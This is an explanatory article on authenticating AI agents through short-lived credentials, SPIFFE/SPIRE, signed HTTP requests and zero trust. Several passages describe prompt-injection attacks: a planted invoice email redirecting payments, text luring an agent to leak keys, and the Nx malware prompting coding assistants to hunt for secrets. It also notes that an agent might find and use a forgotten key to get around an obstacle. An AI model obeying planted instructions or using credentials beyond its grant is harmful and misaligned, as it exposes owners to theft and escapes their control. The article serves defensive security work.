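# Continuous authentication of AI agents by signatures, container integrity and network behaviour

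## What an AI agent is made of and what authentication establishes

Continuous authentication of AI agents is a set of security techniques for checking repeatedly, as long as an agent runs, which agent is making a request and whether it is still the software its owner approved. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly queries a language model (a system that produces text in response to text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) and calls tools or services until a task is done. Agents now send email, change databases and move money, and every service they contact must either accept or refuse their requests.

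Many agents gain access with a fixed credential, a secret such as a password or an API key that stays valid until someone changes or cancels it. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program accepts from another.) *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures that put the share of organisations treating their agents as separate identities at only 21.9%. The rest run them on shared API keys (45.6%) or lend them people's credentials. Continuous authentication replaces or supplements the secret with evidence from signatures, from the software the agent runs in and from its behaviour on the network. Each kind of evidence covers only some parts of an agent.

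### The parts of a deployed agent

Suppose a company's accounts department uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent runs in a container on a rented server, calls a language model that another firm hosts, reads the mailbox where suppliers send their invoices, and pays them through a bank's payments API.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) breaks the work of such a program into steps. It is a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. For the invoice agent, the first step would be a scheduled job that starts it each morning. The agent then sends the model its context, which consists of standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the text of new mail. The model returns output that selects a tool, such as a lookup of the supplier's bank details. The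 agent makes the call, adds the result to the context and sends the context to the model again. This loop ends when the model, or the agent's own logic, treats the task as finished.

A deployment like this has eight parts:

- The model turns context into a choice of next step. Here it runs on the hosting firm's machines, so the company sees its name and its answers but cannot inspect its weights, the numbers that training produced.
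- The instructions, or system prompt, are text that sets out the agent's job and its limits.
- The tools are the operations open to it: read a message, look up a supplier, submit a payment.
- Memory is whatever the agent stores between steps or between runs, such as a note that one supplier always bills in dollars.
- The joining program, often called a harness, runs the loop, passes text to the model and carries out the calls.
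- The container packages the joining program with the files it needs and separates it from other software.
- The host machine runs the container. Here it belongs to a cloud provider.
- The keys are the secrets with which the agent proves itself to the model's host, the mailbox and the bank.

Kasselman and colleagues say the model must never have access to the keys, because a maliciously written email could otherwise cause it to disclose them. In the invoice agent, the model therefore outputs something like "pay 4,200 euros to supplier 118", and the joining program then adds the credential.

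These parts have different owners and change on different schedules. The hosting firm may replace the model, an accountant may edit the instructions, and the memory changes with every run. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an agent's future behaviour can change in this way while its identity and standing credentials stay the same. Agents are also hard to count, because one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous copies, each a separate workload (a running piece of software that needs its own identity).

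### Hashes, keys, certificates and containers

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different hash. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to construct two different files with the same hash, so files can be compared by their hashes.

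A key pair consists of two mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps the private key *sk* secret and gives the public key *pk* to anyone who wants it. To sign a message *m*, the owner computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if *s* came from the matching private key and *m* is unchanged. If someone alters a signed payment order from 4,200 euros to 42,000, verification fails. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on telling AI agents apart for liability purposes, cites the US Digital Signature Standard for two properties that signatures provide. Data origin authentication means that the message came from the holder of the key, and "non-repudiation" means that the holder cannot credibly deny having signed it.

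A public key does not identify its owner. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer that others trust, that the key belongs to a named owner, such as the invoice agent, until a given date. A token is a short piece of data that a service accepts as grounds for access, often with the issuer's signature and a list of permitted actions. Some tokens are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who presents them. Others require proof of possession, a fresh signature showing that the sender holds the private key tied to the token.

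Containers start from an image, a stored bundle of program, libraries and settings. The image digest is a hash that identifies the image's exact contents. A host can start any number of containers from one image, and it keeps each apart from other programs. However, ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so whoever controls the host can generally reach inside them. Containers can also limit what the program inside can reach. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo suggest using a tightly controlled container as a sandbox in which a local agent can execute code while reaching little else.

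### Four questions about one request

When a payment request from the invoice agent arrives at the bank, there are four things to find out, and talk of "verifying an agent" tends to run them together:

- Who is calling? (authentication)
- What may the caller do? (authorization)
- What software is the caller running? (attestation: the production of evidence about a system's state and its appraisal by another party)
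- Is the caller behaving as its owner intends? (monitoring)

An agent can easily pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose it sends the bank a validly signed request to raise its own payment limit. The bank is sure who sent the request but refuses it because the company never granted that permission. Or suppose an intruder has altered the joining program so that it copies every invoice to an outside address. The key and the permissions are still in order, so finding the alteration would require comparing the running software with the approved version.

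An agent can be hijacked even when its software is unchanged. For example, a supplier's email might contain a planted line telling the agent that the supplier's bank account has changed. A hijacked agent has valid credentials and approved software but follows an attacker's instructions, so authentication, authorization and attestation all succeed, and the money goes to the wrong account. The only remaining sign is a payment to an account the company has never used, but this also happens whenever the company takes on a new supplier.

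The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint publication by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a similar hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. Because the attacker acts under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. Better authentication of the agent would have helped little, because the organisation had given the agent too much access and did not review its permissions after deployment.

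People merge the questions partly because working systems answer them together. Kasselman and colleagues arrange identifiers, credentials, authentication, authorization and monitoring as layers, each of which depends on the ones below. In this scheme, the issuer can examine an agent's software, hardware and configuration before issuing a credential, and refuse if the result is unsatisfactory. A bank that accepts a certificate at noon may therefore be relying on a software check made at nine, which the bank did not see and which would not reflect a change made at ten.

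In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public separate questions about identification, authentication, authorization, auditing, and prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model will read). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

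Otsuka and colleagues go further, arguing that every current mechanism authenticates a wrapper, such as a token or a certificate, without examining the model's weights, the system prompt or the intent behind the next tool call. This seems right for authentication in the narrow sense, but less clearly right for identity checks in general, since weights and prompts are files that can be hashed. They describe a proposal to put a hash of the model's parameters into the agent's identity document, though nobody has a comparable measurement for intent.

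### Zero trust

Traditionally, a company checked a user or machine once, at the edge of its network, and then gave it access to a broad collection of resources inside. In *Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST SP 800-207), Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) state the opposite principle: "trust is never granted implicitly but must be continually evaluated". A defender who follows this principle assumes that an attacker is already on the network, and checks requests from inside the building as strictly as those from outside.

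They compare the older arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and then move freely near the gates, all trusted to the level of that single check. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each gate. A policy decision point evaluates each request, and a policy enforcement point between the caller and the resource opens or cuts the connection. The evaluation may consider the caller's identity, the state of its software, the time and the caller's earlier behaviour. Rose and colleagues count applications and other non-human callers among the subjects of these rules, so the principle covered software agents before language models could drive them. Booth and colleagues intend to apply it to AI agents.

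Rose and colleagues use "continually" loosely. They allow that a check made "sometime recently" may be enough for a given transaction, and they leave it to policy whether elapsed time, a new resource or an anomaly triggers a repeat check, weighing security against cost and availability. They also call their tenets an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. The six agencies ask for stricter checks on agents: a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, and a central decision on identity and authorisation for each request. Otherwise, they argue, an attacker who takes over an agent can exploit an "allow" decision left over from start-up. For each payment the invoice agent makes, the bank would verify a new signature and the agent's permission to pay would be re-evaluated, however many payments had already gone through that morning.

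### People have habits, software has copies

In its older sense, continuous authentication means checking throughout a session that the person at the keyboard is still the one who logged in. A password establishes who logged in, but someone else may be using the computer later. *Adaptability of current keystroke and mouse behavioral biometric systems*, a 2026 survey of 81 articles by Subash, Song and colleagues, describes systems that build a profile of a user's typing rhythm or mouse movements and compare it with the user's behaviour throughout the session. Related systems use gait, voice or eye movement. The method depends on such habits being hard for another person to reproduce. Habits also change over time, which produces false alarms, and the survey finds that current keystroke and mouse systems cannot adapt to these changes.

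Software lacks the property that makes this work. Otsuka and colleagues observe that anyone can copy a container image, a model file or an API key indefinitely, and that the copies are cryptographically indistinguishable. A thief who copies the invoice agent's image, instructions and key file has a second invoice agent, whose hashes all match and whose signatures all verify. Telling the two apart requires something that is not copied along with the files. For this, *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes giving agents keys held in hardware, modelled on passkeys, the key pairs that phones and laptops use in place of passwords.

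Behaviour is a poor way to identify an AI agent, although habits help to identify people. A copy has the same tendencies as the original, and the same prompt can lead a model to materially different actions on different occasions. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) nevertheless lists "behavioral consistency tests" among its continuous identity challenges, along with random cryptographic challenges, tests of the agent's claimed capabilities and checks for memory tampering. A consistency test could reveal that an agent has changed or that someone is steering it, so it is mostly useful for monitoring. It could hardly establish which of two identical copies is calling.

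Shajari adds that companies tolerate broad access for trusted employees partly because professional duty, supervision and the prospect of dismissal or prosecution restrain them. An agent faces none of these penalties, so establishing its identity alone reassures a company less than establishing an employee's would.

### From deployment to retirement

The checks change over an agent's life, and the table lists them for the invoice agent. The registry is the company's list of approved agents. The agent manifest records the model, tools, instructions and policies the agent is approved to run with, and the behavioural constraints are stated limits on what it may do.

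| Stage | Identity and keys | Software | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The registry lists the agent and a responsible owner; an issuer certifies its public key | The image digest and the agent manifest match the approved versions | The owner has set constraints, such as permitted network addresses and a payment limit |
| Operation | Each payment request carries a fresh signature; the certificate is current | New measurements still match the approved ones | Connections and payments stay within the constraints |
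| Retirement | Services reject the agent's old keys and tokens; the registry marks it as retired | No container or forgotten copy is still running | No traffic or payment requests appear under its name |

Two of the entries follow the six agencies' recommendations that services deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry and that operators periodically reconcile the registry with the agents actually running. Reconciliation matters most in the bottom row, where a forgotten copy may still hold a working key. Tools are better developed for some stages than for others. Otsuka and colleagues compared ten standards, regulations and guidelines and found that authentication was the most mature function and that no single standard covered an agent's whole life.

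## Fixed credentials and credentials issued at run time

A service can check an agent only if the agent presents a credential. The quickest kind to set up for the invoice agent is an API key. The bank generates a long random string, someone in the accounts department pastes it into a configuration file, and the joining program sends it with every payment request.

The alternative is to give the agent no lasting secret. When the agent starts, software on its machine examines it, and a central service issues it a credential that expires within minutes or hours.

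### The case against fixed keys

A correct key shows the bank only that the sender has the key. NIST's August post on agent identity criticizes API keys mainly because any person or program that obtains one can call the API. The key also travels with each request, so a proxy or logging system that handles the request unencrypted could keep a copy for later use. Hardly anyone disputes this, since it follows from what a bearer credential is. NIST adds that API keys tend to give access to everything the API offers, so a key that the company obtained to look up balances may also allow payments.

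The claim that agents leak secrets more readily than other software is more debatable. An ordinary payroll program may hold a key for years, but it can't be persuaded to print it. An agent reads text written by strangers, so if the key is in the model's context or in a file the agent can open, a line planted in an invoice might lead the agent to put the key in a reply or a web address. Agents also connect to many tools, each with its own settings and logs, and NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. An agent looking for a way around an obstacle may find a forgotten key there and use it. All of this is plausible, and some of it has happened, but measuring how much more likely leaks have become would require comparing leak rates between agents and conventional programs.

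A stolen key also keeps working until someone notices the theft. Copying a key leaves the original in place, so the agent runs as usual, and the thief's requests look like the agent's own. An expiry date would end the thief's access even if nobody discovered the theft.

The argument therefore concerns two properties, long life and bearer use, and a credential can have one without the other. A token that expires in five minutes may still work for anyone who copies it in that time. A private key kept on a disk for three years supports proof of possession, but a thief who copies the file can use the key for the rest of that period.

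### How agents authenticate now

The most widely repeated figures on this come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools to an agent. For example, it can turn "find this customer" into a call to a sales database, for which it usually needs a credential.

Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, reported that 53% of MCP servers relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. OAuth is a standard that lets a user or company grant a program limited access to an account through tokens issued by an authorization server. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells credential management for agents. The team downloaded the README file, which explains a project to its users, from each of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a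 language model classify the credentials each file described.

The survey usually described as covering 5,200 servers covers roughly 3,600, because about 30% of the repositories turned out not to contain real MCP servers. The model could not classify the type of credential used by 26.4% of servers. Even if all of these used OAuth, static credentials would still be more common, at 53% compared with about 35% for OAuth.

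The sample also favours repositories with many stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. A README describes how its author expects people to set up a server, which may differ from what companies do in production. Skverer also did not count leaks. Among servers that use API keys, 79% take the key from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Other programs running under the same user account can often read such values.

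Commercial products show a similar pattern. According to Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff, can use an API key. To set this up, an administrator creates a long-lived token in the system that Copilot will query and uploads it to Microsoft's servers. Copilot then sends the token with every request to that system. Okta, too, has a commercial interest because it sells identity products, but anyone can check how the plugins work.

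Developers choose static keys partly out of haste, but also because some services offer no alternative. MCP adopted OAuth in March 2025, but Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many of the services people want to connect do not support it. To connect an agent to one of these services, a developer has to ask the user for an API key, which often ends up in an insecure configuration file.

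### Two thefts in August 2025

Drift was an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It had standing access to many of those companies' customer records in Salesforce through OAuth tokens held by its owner, Salesloft. In the spring of 2025 an intruder entered Salesloft's GitHub account, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Between 8 and 18 August the intruder used them to export large numbers of records from Salesforce. Google's investigators estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. It ended when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

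The thieves then searched the exported records for more secrets, including cloud access keys and passwords. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data, which was mostly customer support cases.

The argument against fixed keys also applies to this case, even though Drift used OAuth, which Skverer counts as the modern method. Drift's tokens lasted long enough to be worth stealing and worked for anyone who presented them. A company that moves from API keys to OAuth but uses long-lived bearer tokens therefore gains less than the survey's categories suggest. The thieves took the tokens from the company that stored them, so they did not need to trick a language model.

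Agents played a more direct part in an attack on 26 August, when attackers used a publishing token stolen from the Nx project to publish malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool. On each developer's machine, the malicious code looked for GitHub tokens, npm tokens and other keys. Where it found an AI coding assistant, it also prompted the assistant to search the disk for files worth stealing. It then posted the results in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. Within days, thieves were using leaked tokens to make victims' private repositories public, although the attack was by then widely known.

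### Vaults, proxies and rotation

Defenders of API keys can argue that these failures come from how the keys are stored. A vault is a service that keeps secrets encrypted and releases them only to approved programs. Along with its survey, Skverer's team released a tool that fetches the key from Amazon's vault when an MCP server starts and places it in the server's environment variables, so that no configuration file contains it. A proxy goes further by keeping the key out of the agent's container, so a planted instruction cannot make the agent reveal it. The agent sends its payment request without a key, and the proxy, a separate program, adds the key on the way to the bank.

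This objection is right that an agent is a bad place to keep a secret, and its remedy for that problem is good, but the other problems remain. The bank still receives a bearer key that proves only possession, and a thief who obtains it from the vault, the proxy or the bank's logs can use it for as long as before. Skverer admits that the tool does not change how broad the keys are or how long they last. His claim that it leaves no exposed secrets on the machine is too strong, since the running server still has the key in its environment. A vault or proxy must also identify the program making the request. If the invoice agent needs a password to open the vault, the company has only replaced one fixed secret with another.

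Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule, because a secret is more dangerous the longer it lasts. A company that changes the bank key every night limits a thief to one day, even if nobody notices the theft. (The section on keeping a trust decision current covers how much exposure a given lifetime leaves.) However, the bank and every copy of the agent must switch at about the same time, and a copy that misses the change stops working. Kasselman and colleagues list this difficulty among their reasons for rejecting static keys. A company could automate hourly rotation, but it would then have built most of a system for issuing credentials at run time, and its credentials would still work for anyone who copied them.

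### Issuing an identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for naming workloads and giving them short-lived credentials. SPIRE is the best-known software that implements it. Both predate AI agents and treat an agent like any other workload.

A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address. The invoice agent's might be spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-agent, where the first part names the trust domain, the set of workloads that rely on the same signing authority. The identifier is public and proves nothing by itself. SPIRE's job is to make sure that only the right program receives a credential with that name on it. It has a central server, which signs credentials, and a helper program on each machine. (SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an "agent", though it has nothing to do with language models.)

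The process has six steps:

1. **Registration.** An administrator tells the SPIRE server what the invoice agent looks like: which machines it may run on, and which properties, called selectors, its process must have. The selectors might be "runs in the finance section of the cluster", "runs under the invoice-agent service account" and "started from the image with this digest".
2. **Node check.** When a machine starts, its helper contacts the SPIRE server and presents evidence about the machine. On Amazon's cloud, this can be a document in which Amazon states, under its own signature, which virtual machine this is and which account owns it. Elsewhere it may come from a security chip, as the section on remote attestation explains. The server verifies the evidence and gives the helper a certificate of its own.
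3. **Workload check.** The invoice agent's container starts, and the joining program opens a local connection to the helper. It presents no password or key. The helper asks the operating system's kernel which process is at the other end, and asks the container platform for that process's section, service account and image.
4. **Matching.** The helper compares these facts with the registered entries for its machine. If *R* is the set of selectors in an entry and *F* is the set of facts it has found, the process receives that identity only if *R* ⊆ *F*, meaning that every registered selector is among the facts. A process with the right service account but the wrong image gets nothing.
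5. **Issue.** The helper hands over a certificate with the agent's SPIFFE identifier, the matching private key, and the public certificates with which the agent can verify other workloads. By default the certificate lasts one hour. SPIRE can also issue a signed token that lasts five minutes.
6. **Renewal.** About halfway through the certificate's life, the helper obtains a new one with a new key pair and passes it to the agent. If an administrator has deleted the entry in the meantime, the agent receives no replacement, and its last certificate soon expires.

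The first secret disappears in the third step. With a vault alone, the agent needs a credential to get its credential, and whoever deploys it must put that initial secret somewhere. Engineers call this the "secret zero" problem. SPIRE avoids it because other parties report the facts that identify the agent: the cloud provider vouches for the machine, and the kernel and container platform vouch for the process. The image and configuration file contain nothing secret. A thief who copies both and starts the agent on another computer will not get a certificate, because that computer fails the node check. (One of SPIRE's options for the node check, the join token, does bring back a secret, though each token works only once.)

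The company can keep its vault. If the bank accepts only an API key, the invoice agent can present its SPIFFE certificate to a proxy, which fetches the key from the vault and adds it to the payment request. The bank still receives a fixed key, but no agent holds it or needs a password to retrieve it.

The selectors determine how much such a certificate proves. If the administrator registers only a user account, any program running under that account can obtain the invoice agent's identity. Two copies of the agent that match the same entry get certificates with the same name, so the bank cannot tell from the name which copy sent a payment. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a unique, short-lived identity for each agent instead, partly because agents update themselves and may act for many users at once.

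Renewal is also a limited check, because SPIRE examines the process when it connects to the helper and then sends later certificates over the same connection without examining it again. An agent that stays connected for a week can receive hundreds of certificates after one examination of its software. Even a new examination would identify the image the container started from but miss any change made in memory since then, and a hijacked agent would also pass.

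### The remaining long-lived key

A more fundamental objection is that somebody always has to keep a long-lived key. The SPIRE server signs certificates with a private key, and anyone who steals that key can issue a certificate in the name of any agent in the company. Amazon's statements about its machines also depend on a key that Amazon keeps.

Every scheme needs a lasting secret somewhere, but with credentials issued at run time, the agents themselves don't have to hold one. Suppose a company runs 200 agents and each uses ten services. With fixed keys, it may have 2,000 secrets in files and environment variables, and each secret leaves the machine whenever an agent uses it in a call. With run-time issue, the company has one signing key to guard. That key never travels with a request and can stay inside special hardware, while the services that check certificates need only its public half.

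*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) applies the same idea across company boundaries. It was written at Anthropic for platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement naming the agent, and the agent exchanges this statement for an access token at the authorization server that protects the service it needs. The service's owner sets up trust once, by pointing to the platform's published keys. For the invoice agent, the company and the bank would never share a secret, but the bank would depend on the platform to guard its signing key.

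Concentrating trust in this way has drawbacks. The signing key should be stolen much less often than API keys are, but a single theft would do far more damage. The agents also depend on the issuing service being available. If SPIRE issues one-hour certificates and renews them after 30 minutes, an outage longer than about 30 minutes begins to cut agents off. Kasselman and colleagues write that automatic renewal removes the risk of downtime from expired credentials, but that is true only while the issuer is working. For a company with one agent and one service, an API key in a vault may be a reasonable choice.

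### The AIMS draft

Kasselman and colleagues' draft, discussed in the previous section, applies these ideas to AI agents under the name Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It treats an agent as a workload, so agents do not need an identity system of their own. The draft combines SPIFFE, OAuth and WIMSE (a family of IETF specifications for identifying workloads across different systems) and adds no new protocol. Five of the six people who wrote it work for firms that sell cloud, security or identity services, and the sixth works at OpenAI.

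Under the draft, every agent must have exactly one identifier, which may be a SPIFFE identifier, and a credential that cryptographically ties the identifier to the agent. The credential must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. A note calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" (a common practice that engineers should avoid), largely for the reasons given above. The draft allows SPIFFE's short-lived bearer tokens, so in practice it treats being long-lived as a more serious fault than being a bearer token.

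The same rules apply when an agent asks an OAuth authorization server for a token. The agent must authenticate with its short-lived credential, and the draft rules out the static client secret that many OAuth programs still use. The draft also warns against passing access tokens along inside a service, where an attacker might find one in a log or crash dump and use it for a different transaction. It recommends transaction tokens instead, each valid only for one operation with its exact details. An attacker who found the token for the invoice agent's payment of 4,200 euros could not use it to send 42,000.

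The draft's rule that the language model must never have access to credentials covers the agent's own credentials and any that its tools need. The joining program can enforce this for keys it manages, but it has less control over what people type. NIST observes that individuals commonly give agents their own passwords, and that an agent can request them through MCP's elicitation feature, which lets it ask the user for more information. MCP's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a password that a user types into the conversation has already reached the model.

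The issuer assesses signals of the agent's condition, which AIMS calls posture, before granting a credential and again at each renewal. Depending on the result, the issuer can refuse the credential or change its identifier and lifetime. For example, a company might give the invoice agent a one-hour certificate on a machine with hardware evidence and a ten-minute certificate on one without. The draft therefore requires more at renewal than SPIRE does when it sends new certificates over an open connection.

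The AIMS draft requires no particular method, evidence format or verifier for the check. Acceptable signals range from evidence produced by a trusted execution environment (hardware-isolated memory that can attest to the code inside it) to "operator assertions", in which the company declares that its agent is in order. The draft suggests using several independent signals where the risk is high. This flexibility makes AIMS usable on laptops and old servers as well as in modern data centres, but it also means that the bank can learn almost nothing about the agent's software from a certificate that satisfies the draft. The credential may include the attestation evidence, but the bank would have to insist on seeing it.

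The IETF's WIMSE working group adopted the proposal in 2026, and a working group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, has replaced the July version by Kasselman and colleagues. Adoption makes the text the group's starting point, and the group can still change any part of it, including its omission of attestation methods, before it becomes a published specification.

### NIST's project on agent identity

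NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds working examples of security systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed such a project for software and AI agents. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary of the proposal by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists SPIFFE and SPIRE, OAuth and MCP among the standards under consideration. The project would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first. This is a significant omission for a bank, because its customers' agents come from outside. The project would be more useful to a company managing its own agents inside its own network.

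Progress since then has mostly been in guidance. In its August post, NIST recommended short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens with proof of possession, but cautioned that moving to modern protocols does not by itself fix overly broad access. In September NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which contains the design principles NIST had promised in August.

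The demonstration has not begun. Galluzzo still describes it as planned, and the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) The NCCoE has published a summary of the responses to the concept paper and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. It has not yet decided whether a demonstration or some other product would help most. Companies that want to replace their agents' API keys can already use SPIRE and OAuth, but they have to work out for themselves how to combine the two and which checks an agent should pass before it receives a credential.

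## What a digital signature proves about an agent

Once the invoice agent has a short-lived credential and a private key, it can sign the payment requests it sends to the bank. It also relies on earlier signatures. The issuer signed its credential, and the firm that trained its language model may have signed the model's files. These signatures all use much the same mathematics, but each one, if valid, proves something different.

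| Signed object | Signer | What a valid signature proves | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | The company's issuing service | The issuer tied this public key to this agent's name until a stated time | Any service that already has the issuer's public key and trusts the issuer |
| Request | The agent | Someone with the agent's private key signed the covered parts of this message | The receiver, and anyone to whom the receiver later shows the stored request |
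| Agent card (a published description of an agent) | The agent's publisher | The publisher vouched for this exact description | Anyone with the publisher's public key |
| Model files | The model's publisher | These are the files the publisher signed | Anyone with the files and the publisher's public key |

### The credential

WIMSE, the family of IETF specifications on which the AIMS draft builds, has its own credential format, the workload identity token. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) describes a token that contains the agent's identifier (which can be a SPIFFE identifier), its public key and an expiry time, typically some hours away, all signed by the issuer. The token works only if the agent proves that it holds the matching private key.

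The bank can verify the token only if it already has the issuer's public key. Campbell and colleagues require receivers to load these keys in advance through a secure channel, along with a list of the trust domains each issuer may vouch for. If the bank instead fetched the key from a link in the token, it would accept tokens from anyone able to set up an issuer. The draft mainly describes calls within one trust domain, so the company and the bank would have to arrange the exchange of keys themselves.

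The token also doesn't show where the agent keeps its private key. A token signed with a key in an ordinary file can look identical to one signed with a key locked inside a security chip, and Campbell and colleagues warn receivers not to assume the key is in a chip. Proving that it is requires signed hardware measurements, which the section on remote attestation covers.

### One signed payment request

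Suppose the agent wants to pay 4,200 euros to supplier 118. It sends the order over HTTP, the protocol in which web programs exchange requests and responses. Salowey and Sheffer (2026), in *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures*, specify what the agent must sign. They build on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing chosen parts of a request. For this payment, the signature covers the following:

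| Component | Value in this request |
|---|---|
| Method | POST, which submits something new |
| Path and query | /payments, with an empty query |
| Content type | application/json |
| Content digest | The SHA-256 hash of the body, {"supplier":118,"amount":4200,"currency":"EUR"} |
| Workload identity token | The agent's current token |
| Audience | https://api.bank.example/payments |
| Created and expires | 12:00 and 12:05 |
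| Nonce | A random value that the agent uses only once |
| Tag | A fixed label that marks this as a WIMSE signature |

The joining program writes these components out in a standard text format *B*, computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *B*) and sends *s* along with the request. The bank rebuilds *B* from the request it received and runs Verify(*pk*, *B*, *s*), taking *pk* from the token. Salowey and Sheffer require the bank to validate the token before the signature. A sensible order for all the checks would be:

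1. Read the trust domain in the token, find the issuer's public key for that domain in the bank's own records, and verify the token's signature and expiry.
2. Find the signature with the WIMSE tag, and reject the request if there is more than one.
3. Check that the signature has not expired.
4. Compare the audience with the addresses in the bank's own configuration.
5. Hash the body and compare the result with the content digest.
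6. Verify the signature with the public key from the token.
7. Look for the nonce among those the bank has recently accepted, and reject the request if it is there.
8. Decide whether the invoice agent may make this payment.

The first seven checks are authentication and the last is authorization. The bank returns the same error whether the token or the signature fails, so an attacker cannot learn which was wrong.

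The nonce check is only a recommendation because it is hard to do across many machines. If a bank ran 20 servers and each kept its own list of nonces, someone who captured the request could get each server to accept it once before 12:05, and the company might pay the same bill 20 times. The bank could prevent this by sharing one list among its servers or refusing to pay the same invoice number twice.

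The agent can also require the bank to sign its response and include the request's nonce in it. Without this, a dishonest proxy could replace "paid" with "failed", and the agent might pay again. Many of the tools agents use have no such protection. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of more than 1,900 MCP servers, 99.4% of which had no message signing, cryptographic identity checks or replay protection. Sharif also promotes a signing scheme for MCP, so an independent count would be useful, but even if the survey contains modest errors, the vast majority of these servers lack the protections.

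### Leaving out the method or the host

An outsider can't easily alter a request sent over an encrypted connection. Alteration is mostly a concern at proxies and load balancers, which decrypt requests before they reach the program that handles them.

Suppose the agent sends GET /payments/731 to look up a scheduled payment, and the signature does not cover the HTTP method. A compromised proxy could change GET to DELETE and cancel the payment. The path is the same and neither request has a body, so the signature would still verify.

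Salowey and Sheffer deliberately leave the host name out of the signature, because proxies often rewrite it for legitimate reasons and signing it would make those requests fail. The signature covers the audience instead, which is the address of the intended recipient. Suppose a company has accounts at two banks that use the same payment software. If neither the host name nor the audience were signed, an intruder at the first bank could forward a payment order to the second, which would pay it again. With the audience signed, the second bank sees the first bank's address and refuses the order. The second bank has to compare the audience with its own configuration, not with the host field, because the host field is unsigned and the intruder can write anything in it.

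WIMSE also offers a simpler method, the proof token. *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) defines it as a signed token that is sent with the request and contains the audience, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the workload identity token. The signature does not cover the request's method, query or body, so a dishonest proxy could change an amount in the request from 4,200 to 42,000 euros and the proof token would still pass every check.

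Adding a transaction token with the exact payment details to the request partly solves this problem. The proof token must then include the transaction token's hash, and the bank can compare the order with those details. Proof tokens also work outside HTTP, for example in message queues, but for a payment sent over HTTP, signing the message itself seems better.

### Mutual TLS

TLS is the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections. Usually only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the client presents one too, and when the connection opens, each side proves that it holds its private key. TLS then protects everything sent over that connection from alteration, including each request's method, host and body, so the agent doesn't need to sign each one.

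Authenticating the agent through its TLS connection would be simpler than signing requests, and would cover the whole request, if the connection ran directly from the agent to the bank's payment program, but often it doesn't. Kasselman and colleagues point out that proxies, gateways and load balancers commonly end the TLS connection and open a new one. The payment program is then connected to the load balancer and must trust it to identify the caller. A signed request can pass through these machines with its signature intact.

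Signed requests also leave better records. Both sides of a TLS connection share the keys that protect the data, so the bank could fabricate any entry in its own log. A stored request signed by the agent is evidence the bank could not have made alone. However, a signed request isn't tied to one connection, so it needs an audience, an expiry time and a nonce. The two methods are compatible, and WIMSE expects agents to send signed requests over ordinary TLS.

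### How websites verify visiting agents

The bank and the company can exchange keys in advance, but an online shop receives visits from agents whose operators it has never dealt with. Websites have traditionally identified such visitors by the User-Agent header, a line of text that a program sends to identify itself, or by lists of IP addresses. Anyone can fake this header, and an address at a cloud provider may belong to a different customer next month.

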